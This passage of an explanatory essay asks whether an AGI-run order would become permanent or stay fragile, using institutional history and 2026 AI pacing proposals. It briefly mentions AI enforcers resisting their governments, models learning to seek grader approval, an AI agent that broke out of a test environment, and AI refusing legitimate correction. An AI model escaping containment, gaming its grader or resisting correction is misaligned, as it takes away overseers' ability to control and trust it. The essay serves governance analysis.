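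The political scientist Paul Pierson argued that politics is even more prone to lock-in than markets, because a party that wins power can rewrite the rules to make its own defeat less likely, whereas an established product can still lose customers to a better one. On this theory, an institution's hazard rate should fall as people invest more in it. That fits constitutions better than premodern states, perhaps because people's investment in their institutions doesn't deter a conquering army.

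### Changing without ending

The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen objected that theories of persistence tend to treat institutions as either stable or broken. They described four ways institutions change, three of which can leave the old rules formally in place.

| Kind of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | A country abolishes its monarchy |
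| Layering | People add new rules beside the old ones | A government adds private accounts to a public pension |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while conditions change | The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 from 2009 to 2025, while inflation cut what it could buy by about a third |
| Conversion | People use the old rules for a new purpose | The US Congress used its power over trade between states to ban racial discrimination in hotels |

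Which type of change is likely depends on whether defenders of the old rules can veto changes, and on how much freedom officials have in applying those rules. Strong vetoes prevent displacement but encourage drift, because they also stop people from updating the rules.

The permanent institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would have extremely strong vetoes, because its AI staff could stop anyone from rewriting its goal. But drift in this sense can happen without any change to the goal. A minimum wage fixed in dollars would lose its effect through inflation even if the legislators who wrote it lived forever. The institution could avoid drift only by letting its staff adapt its rules to new conditions, which would also give them room for conversion.

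### How Genoa undermined its own peace

The economist Avner Greif and the political scientist David Laitin asked why some institutions grow stronger as they operate while others grow weaker. An institution lasts as long as everyone who could break its rules does better by keeping them. That depends on conditions such as wealth, military strength and loyalty, which seem fixed from year to year but which the institution slowly changes. The institution reinforces itself if these changes make people willing to keep the rules in a wider range of situations, and undermines itself if they narrow that range.

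Medieval Genoa is one of their main examples. In the twelfth century a few powerful clans shared control of the city through elected consuls. From 1154 the emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened the cities of northern Italy, and the clans cooperated. When the threat faded in the 1160s, they went to war with one another.

In 1194 the Genoese began hiring a nobleman from another city, called a podestà, to govern for a year. He brought about twenty soldiers and two judges, had to avoid close ties with local families, and left when his term ended. His force was too small to rule Genoa but large enough to decide a fight in favor of whichever clan was attacked, so no clan could expect to gain by attacking first.

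Suppose two clans can each raise 100 fighters, and the podestà adds 20 to the defender's side, so an attack would fail. Each clan still has to be ready in case the arrangement breaks down, so it fortifies its houses and recruits more followers. If one clan grows to 300 fighters and the other to 260, the larger clan outnumbers its rival and the podestà together, and the podestà can no longer keep the peace even though his powers are unchanged.

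Greif and Laitin argue that Genoa's system undermined itself in roughly this way. It restrained the clans without giving them a reason to disarm, and it encouraged other groups in the city to organise. The system lasted, with interruptions, until 1339, and long factional struggles followed.

In the eleventh century, Venice's leading families defeated an attempt to make the office of doge hereditary, and they then limited the doge's power. By 1268 they were choosing him through an elaborate series of lotteries and votes that no clan could expect to control. A private army was of little use in winning such an election, so clan loyalties weakened, which made the rules easier to maintain. The republic survived until Napoleon conquered it in 1797.

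Two cases whose endings scholars already know can't establish the theory, especially since a lagoon also protected Venice. But it does suggest what to measure before an order fails. MacAskill imagines two countries building AI systems to enforce a treaty between them. If both countries keep expanding their own forces in case the treaty collapses, the AI enforcers are in the podestà's position, however loyal they are. If the treaty makes those forces so useless that both countries dismantle them, the treaty should become more secure over time.

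### Would AGI remove the old causes of collapse?

Napoleon's conquest of Venice is an example of foreign intervention, one of four past causes of instability that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list in their essay for Forethought. They argue that AGI could remove all four.

| Past cause | Example | How AGI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | A US fleet arrived in 1853, and Japan began rearming with guns after largely suppressing them | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
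| Ageing and death | A dictator's successor has different views | Medicine might end ageing, and AI systems needn't die at all |
| New technologies and ways of organising society | Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy | A dominant group would be too far ahead for any invention to let a weak rival defeat it, and invention might eventually stop |
| Rebellion | An army overthrows the government or refuses to defend it | Loyal AI systems would replace human supporters and vastly outmatch any rebels |

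The paper doesn't claim that this list is complete, and uses it only to argue that past instability isn't strong evidence against future stability. That conclusion is reasonable. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century and has killed nobody since 1978, so even a very common cause of death can disappear. Similarly, if AI soldiers never wanted to rebel, past rates of mutiny would be irrelevant to them.

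A permanent order would still have to be far more stable than past ones. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of ending about 4,800 times lower than that of the empires Ciliberti studied. Cutting the risk from every past cause by 99% would extend the average lifetime only to about 30,000 years.

Removing one cause can also make another worse. Barbarossa's threat helped keep Genoa's clans at peace, and they fought when that threat faded. A world government would have no foreign enemies, but it would also lose any unity they had created. Finnveden and colleagues could reply that AI officials wouldn't need an enemy to stay united. That reply is weaker if the officials enforce a bargain among people or countries that still have their own forces.

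The historical record also can't rule out causes that nobody has seen yet. Ciliberti's 168 empires lasted about 50,000 years in total. If some danger never ended any of them, its true rate could be as high as about 0.006% a year, by the same statistical rule that applied to the AI trading agents. A danger at that rate would end an order after about 17,000 years on average. This limit covers only dangers that those empires could have met, so the record gives no rate for dangers that AGI would introduce, such as a flaw shared by every AI official.

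### What a dictator would gain by not ageing

Sandberg has separately tested one item on the list, the effect of aging. He used records of political leaders to work out how much a leader's age affects the yearly chance of losing power, and estimated that dictators who didn't age would rule for about four more years. The average dictator in those records ruled for roughly twelve years.

If the risk were level throughout a dictator's rule, the four extra years would mean that it fell from about 8.3% a year to 6.25%, so ageing would account for only a quarter of it. Sandberg found that dictators face the greatest danger just after taking power. It then declines as they get rid of competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of age. Relatively few die at home in bed, and most lose power to the people around them. Ancient Rome was similar. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count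 in which 43 of 69 emperors died violently.

Loyal subordinates, such as the copies of Stalin in MacAskill's example, would therefore help a dictator more than a longer life would. A longer life may also matter little to the regime, since *When Dictators Die* (2016) concludes that the autocratic system usually survives an autocrat's death.

A small average gain is also compatible with a few rulers lasting for centuries. If 1% of dictators gained 400 years each and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would still be four years. Caplan believes there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had become immortal, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed both men. To have an 80% chance of ruling from 1953 until Sandberg's interview in 2018, Stalin would have needed a risk of losing power of about 0.34% a year, an eighteenth of the average for an unageing dictator.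 Caplan might be right about Stalin even if Sandberg is right about dictators in general. No past ruler has lived long enough to show whether a risk that low could last for centuries.

Regular elections make a leader's lifespan matter less. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup argues that democratic institutions keep replacing leaders before they grow old. Sandberg proposes term limits to stop people from holding a post forever, but these work only if someone can enforce them.

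### Old names and new contents

The churches, monarchies and old constitutions often cited as evidence that institutions can last a very long time are a biased sample, because hardly anyone remembers the sects and dynasties that vanished within a generation. Only 14 of the roughly 900 national constitutions ever adopted have reached the age of 100, according to The Local, which cites research by Ginsburg and Melton. If half of all constitutions ended every 20 years regardless of age, about 3% would last a century, or 28 out of 900. Many of the 900 are less than a hundred years old and haven't had the chance, so 14 is about the number that luck alone would produce.

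Norway's constitution of 1814 is one of the survivors, and Ginsburg and Melton attribute its long life to how easily Norwegians can change it. Parliament has to wait for an election between proposing an amendment and voting on it, but it has still changed a great deal of the text, including removing a ban on Jews entering the country. The constitution's survival therefore did not preserve all of its original rules.

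Repeated amendments can change a constitution as much as replacing it does. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features. New constitutions correlated at 0.53 with the ones they replaced, while constitutions after a year with amendments correlated at 0.98 with their earlier versions. If the text kept drifting from the original at that rate, about 31 years with amendments would change it as much as a typical replacement, but the researchers would still count it as the same constitution.

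A regime can also outlast its constitutions. The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and the time of their study, yet its government had remained consistently authoritarian. Colombia went through several changes of regime under one constitution. Colombia would therefore rank as more stable than the Dominican Republic in a survival study of constitutions, but less stable in a survival study of regimes.

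Churches and monarchies have often lasted in the Norwegian way, by changing. The medieval Catholic Church condemned lending money at interest, and the Vatican now has its own bank. English monarchs once chose their own ministers and vetoed laws they disliked, but no British monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708. If monarchs had insisted on keeping that power, Britain might well have become a republic.

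These examples support the view that an order can last by keeping its procedures and letting their results change. They give much weaker support to the idea that an institution could pursue one exact goal for millions of years, because most of the oldest institutions survived by giving up some of what their founders wanted. Finnveden and colleagues can answer that no founder has ever had staff who could remember the original goal perfectly and never wanted anything else. That is true, so the record of past institutions cannot show how long such a staff would last.

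## What each picture implies for safety work and governance

Governments and AI companies have to make policy before anyone knows how long an order run by AI would last. If a permanent order may be only years away, the most urgent task is to stop anyone from locking in a bad one, or even a decent one too early. If every order stays fragile, the most urgent task is upkeep, which means defences, repairs, monitoring, and institutions that people can fund and staff indefinitely.

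Suppose a foundation has $10 billion. If it expects lock-in within a decade, it should spend about $1 billion a year and then close, because money left over after lock-in will change little. If it expects lasting fragility, it might invest the money at 3% and spend the $300 million return each year indefinitely.

Safety researchers' priorities also depend on which picture is right. If lock-in is near, whom AI systems obey matters a great deal. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, enforcing this with security that limits even senior executives, and buying military AI from several suppliers. Better methods of keeping an AI system's goals stable could then be dangerous, since a tyrant could use them too. If civilization stays fragile, those methods are what it most lacks, and researchers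 will have to repeat their tests on every new generation of models.

Corrigible AI systems, which let their overseers correct them, are useful whether civilization settles into a permanent order or stays fragile, but anyone who seizes the overseers' position controls the systems too. MacAskill therefore also wants researchers to work on giving AI systems good values of their own. A system with such values might refuse a usurper's orders, but it might also refuse a legitimate correction.

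### Watching everyone

Worldwide surveillance can be a safeguard or a disaster, depending on which picture is right. Suppose easily made weapons give civilization a 0.1% chance of destruction each year, and watching everyone would cut this to 0.01%. Over a century, the chance of destruction would fall from 9.5% to 1%. Suppose also that each year there is a 0.2% chance that someone uses the surveillance system to set up a tyranny, or about 18% over a century.

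If tyrannies last 30 years on average, the surveillance system adds about five expected years of tyranny and gives a much better chance of survival. Many people would accept that. If AGI makes tyranny permanent, the 18% chance of tyranny is a chance of losing the whole future, and it is twice the reduction in the chance of destruction. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction should then support the system only if the risk of abuse is below 0.09% a year, the amount by which surveillance lowers the risk of destruction.

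AGI would also remove one of the old limits on surveillance, its reliance on human staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people, and when citizens occupied its offices in December 1989, the officers inside did not shoot. AI systems loyal to a ruler might use force in the same situation.

Even if the fragility picture is right, surveillance has serious drawbacks. It must catch nearly every attempted attack for as long as the weapons remain possible, and a society that trusts it may neglect vaccines, clean air and secure software, which would make a missed attack more harmful.

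Inspectors could watch equipment instead of people. Large data centres, DNA suppliers and makers of advanced chips are few enough to inspect, and a dictator could learn little from records of their activity about who opposes the regime. Inspections would miss a weapon made from common materials, such as the glass and batteries in Bostrom's example. But they are much easier to undo than surveillance of people, because nobody can be sure that every copy of a recording of someone's private life is gone.

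To help judge other proposals, readers can also ask what each would keep stable, what upkeep it needs, how it could fail, and whether people could undo it.

### Treaties that machines enforce

A treaty enforced by AI, as MacAskill imagines it, would preserve a division of power between countries that might otherwise fight. Even a temporary treaty could benefit both sides, because they would avoid war.

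A treaty would need constant inspection, repeated whenever either side changed its military or police systems. This would require much better tools for understanding what happens inside an AI system. In the AGI-enforced constitution that MacAskill describes for Forethought, the enforcers would also search for attempts to build disloyal military or police systems. The treaty would need the same search, so it would involve some surveillance.

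The treaty could fail if one country hid a factory, if all the enforcers shared a flaw, or if events made its terms meaningless. For instance, a limit on the number of armed robots would mean little once one robot could do the work of a thousand. The countries could undo the treaty only if it included a procedure for ending it. Otherwise, enforcers loyal to the text would resist both governments, even if both regretted the agreement.

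### Agreements with an end date

MacAskill proposes making major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. He recommends this especially for questions nobody yet knows the right answer to, such as what rights AI systems should have and who should own space.

Thomas Jefferson proposed something similar when he wrote to James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. He took the figure from mortality tables, which implied that most of the adults alive when a constitution was adopted would be dead by then. His reasoning would fail for people who don't age, since the generation that wrote the constitution would still be alive to renew it.

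MacAskill also suggests measuring a law's term by the amount of computation done instead of by the calendar, so that the term keeps pace with AI thinking. But if computation grew tenfold every year, a law set to last for 20 years of computing at today's rate would expire in about 20 months, leaving human voters little time to debate its renewal.

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is his example of success. Its founders began with interim agreements in the 1960s, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. Knowing that the first terms were provisional helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Those countries still had bargaining power when negotiations on the permanent terms began. A country that had run an AGI project for nine years might no longer need anyone's consent,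 so an end date protects the weaker parties only if they are still strong enough to insist on it.

An end date can also weaken cooperation before it arrives. Suppose two countries each gain 3 units a year while both respect a limit on AI. A country that cheats gains 5 units in the first year, and after that each gets only 1. Cooperation is then worthwhile if the chance that the relationship continues for another year is at least

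(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 50%.

In the last year of a treaty that nobody expects to renew, the chance of it continuing is zero, so both sides will cheat. Each can foresee this, so each has less reason to cooperate the year before. Fast AI progress makes this worse by raising the gain from cheating. If a year of cheating were worth 50 units, cooperation would require a 96% chance of the treaty continuing. MacAskill expects countries to find out quickly when a rival cheats, which would shrink the gain. Governments could also negotiate a renewal years before the old agreement ends.

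### Threatening to wreck a rival's project

States might prevent a monopoly on AI without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate the world through AI, by means ranging from cyberattacks on its training runs to strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make this deterrence more stable, they recommend that states spell out what would provoke an attack and build data centres far from cities.

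This would preserve a balance of power in which no side is allowed to pull far ahead. Countries would maintain it by spying on each other, preparing attacks, and leaving their own data centres vulnerable, since a country with an excellent defence could ignore the threat of attack.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough to know when to strike, or that a strike would reliably stop it. If rivals had a 60% chance of noticing a secret project and a 70% chance of destroying it once they noticed, the project would still succeed 58% of the time. Analysts at the RAND research institute object that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading, because this doctrine requires a state to attack first over something its rival is still building, rather than threaten to retaliate if attacked.

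Supporters can reply that a 42% chance of losing an enormously expensive project, followed by a war, would deter most governments. It might not deter a government that expected to rule the world if it succeeded, or to fall under another's rule if it didn't try.

Faster change would add to the danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a twentieth century that runs ten times faster, in which the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. If misread evidence had a 1% chance each year of setting off an attack on data centres, the chance of at least one such attack within 30 years would be 26%.

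People who mainly fear a permanent tyranny may accept that risk, since sabotage could stop a would-be dominant power. For people who expect lasting fragility, the doctrine creates another way civilization could collapse. Although a state can withdraw its threat of sabotage at any time, doing so wouldn't undo a war the threat had already caused.

### Defence for everyone

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours making everyone harder to attack. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes speeding up the development of technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as indoor air cleaning, secure software and better ways of checking information. He calls this "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive or decentralised.

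The proposal aims to keep power widely spread, not to preserve any particular law or government. It suits both pictures unusually well, because defences such as better air filters are useful against any epidemic and don't help a dictator much. Defenders would have to keep replacing filters and fixing software for as long as attackers keep improving. The approach would fail if some kind of attack stayed much easier than defence, and wide access to powerful AI would then make matters worse.

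Wide access can also be impossible to reverse. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't recall the copies. A government that wants to be able to reverse its decisions later should be more cautious about allowing the release of weights than about letting many people use a model through a service that its operator can change.

Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) proposes giving governments the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if defences prove too slow. Large AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, and each signature would cover every chip, so no country could exempt its own chips.

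The number of signatures required affects how often AI computing would stop by mistake. If all three bodies had to sign, and each had a 1% chance per year of wrongly refusing, independently of the others, the chance of a mistaken stop would be about 3% per year. Requiring only two signatures would lower it to about 0.03%, but two bodies could then keep the chips running when the third had rightly seen a danger.

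### Stopping short of superintelligence

Others want a halt before anyone builds superintelligence. More than 50,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The signatories call for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it (full text in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*).

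A halt would cap AI ability, and the cap would get harder to enforce over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If this continued for five years, a model that once cost $1 billion in computing to train would cost about $4 million, even if chips got no cheaper. Inspectors would have to monitor many more data centres, including much smaller ones. Governments could slow this trend by restricting research on more efficient training methods, but they would then have to monitor researchers as well as data centres.

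US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejects a pause because, he says, China wouldn't join it (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). MacAskill suggests that both governments might agree to slow down, because their leaders already hold power and could lose it if the economy doubled every six months. Some limits would also be easy to check. The United States could pledge to build only a fixed number of power stations a year, let China see that it was keeping the pledge, and invite China to do the same.

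On the lock-in picture, a halt delays the technology that would make a permanent order possible, but an authority able to enforce it on everyone might itself become the dominant institution. On the fragility picture, a halt gives people time to build defences but does not remove existing weapons and diseases. The open letter's conditions for ending the halt are vague. If "broad" agreement meant nearly everyone, a few scientists could keep the prohibition in force forever. If it meant a bare majority, companies might try to hire enough scientists to form one.

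A narrower approach is to pause only when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that the model's developer should then pause some of its work, and that other developers should pause too once notified. They would resume after putting adequate precautions in place. The weakness of this approach is that a danger nobody has thought to test for triggers no pause.

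### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later 1,224. The signatories believe that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress, according to Fortune (2026), and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that they don't ask anyone to slow down yet (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

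This modest request makes sense on both pictures, because the ability to slow AI is useful whether the danger is a sudden takeover or a series of accidents. Its main risk is that whoever owns the tools for slowing AI everywhere could also decide who may have AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must slow their models' improvement so that safety work can keep up. He outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to employees'. The law would also let the government block risky training and would impose a waiting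 period before a much stronger new model may help build the next one.

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which Amodei said could get longer over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). That is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he proposes for the law, as Parekh notes (*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, 2026). Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

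A waiting period limits speed and sets no ceiling. Its effect therefore depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve itself.

| Time to build each new model | Models per year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 4 |

The wait makes little difference while people still do much of the work, but it matters a great deal once AI systems do nearly all of it. The design makes sense if the main fear is a sudden leap that hands power to one company. A company could get around the rule by making hundreds of small updates and never declaring a new model, so the evaluators would have to decide what counts as a new model. They would need enough expertise to make that decision, and enough independence to tell a company to stop even if many of their friends work there.

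The plan is easy to undo because Anthropic can drop its own waiting period and a legislature can repeal a law. Amodei also wants US federal rules mainly to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he opposes using them to shield companies from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees on both points but doubts the strategy behind them. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread to other companies, but Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race toward superintelligence also encourages them to race.

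David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected in September to letting the industry police itself. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that competition. The objection matters most on the lock-in picture, because rules meant to prevent a concentration of power could create one if only the richest companies could afford to comply. This is a reason to have people outside the companies write the rules and to exempt small developers, but it doesn't show that untested models are safe.

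On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that people should decide how capable superintelligence may become relative to humans. They proposed limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before exceeding each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

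One proposal is to measure a model's ability by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text before any further training. A model that always gave the correct next word a one in ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores even though they help its competitors, because he considers shared safety measures more urgent (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

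A cap on perplexity would still let models become more capable in other ways. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared models whose weights anyone can download. Models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models did, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, ten years under a fixed cap would bring at least five years' worth of progress. Ivanov is far from certain that it is, especially since companies would put more effort into the uncapped methods.

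Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026) warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. That could undermine the purpose of a safety rule, given the evidence that such training can teach models to seek their grader's approval.

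If the limits worked, they would preserve people's ability to keep control. They need continual upkeep, because someone must keep judging both the models and the safeguards. They would also be easier to loosen than to tighten, since a company that has already built a model above a newly lowered limit will resist giving it up. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of a test environment, and that the company says the pause set it back relative to its competitors. A company is unlikely to pause often unless its rivals must pause too.

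### What helps on both pictures

Some measures are worth having whether the next order turns out to be permanent or fragile, but none of them is free.

| Measure | If lock-in is near | If fragility lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments that people can reverse | An early mistake need not become permanent | People can adapt the rules to new dangers | Partners trust them less |
| Power spread among many groups | No small group can fix the order alone | One bad decision or hacked system does less damage | Decisions take longer, and more groups may have dangerous tools |
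| Recovery plans that people have tested | People can switch off disloyal AI systems and still run essential services | Society recovers faster from a shock | Spare staff and equipment sit idle for years |

Spreading power is safest when it means sharing the right to approve a dangerous step. If 100 groups could each build a weapon able to destroy civilization, and each had a 0.1% chance per year of using it, the chance of disaster would be about 9.5% a year. If using it required the consent of all 100, that chance would be close to zero, but the groups would also be very unlikely to agree to use it against an incoming asteroid. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends a middle course, with data centres and chip factories spread across democratic countries and many groups able to use the best AI systems. That would give several governments the means to resist a takeover, but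 it would also give thieves more places to steal from.

A recovery plan that nobody has tried is much less likely to work than it appears. If restoring a power grid takes 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of working, the whole plan has only about a 36% chance. A rehearsal shows which steps fail while there is still time to fix them. A government might run its tax office and hospitals without AI for a week each year, which would be slow and unpopular, and would get harder as fewer people remembered how to do the work. A tyranny could also rehearse its recovery, so it matters whether the plan restores an elected government or just whoever was in charge.

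Some reversible measures require little sacrifice if people adopt them early. MacAskill suggests agreeing now to limit claims on resources in space, with the limits taking effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Few companies would oppose this, since they would lose nothing today. But because so little is at stake now, governments mostly don't take the subject seriously enough to negotiate.

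### When good safeguards expire

If people can reverse anything, they can also repeal good safeguards. Suppose a ban on biological weapons needs renewal every 20 years and has a 90% chance of passing each time. It would have a 59% chance of surviving its first five renewals and would last 200 years on average. But the knowledge of how to make the weapons may last as long as civilization does. The ban's success could also turn people against it, because after a century without an attack, inspections would look like an expensive response to a danger nobody alive had seen.

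Repealing some safeguards is irreversible, even though the safeguards themselves are reversible, because a single lapse can have permanent effects. For example, if a ban on sending settlers' spacecraft to other stars lapsed for one year and companies launched a million of them, restoring the ban would not bring the spacecraft back.

This suggests different defaults for different rules. A ban on an irreversible action could stay in force until voters decide twice, years apart, to lift it. A power that officials could abuse, such as surveillance of citizens, could expire unless voters renew it. Someone would still have to decide which default applies. A government that wants to keep its surveillance system will argue that ending it would expose the country to an attack from which nobody could recover, and it may be right if weapons of mass destruction are easy to make.
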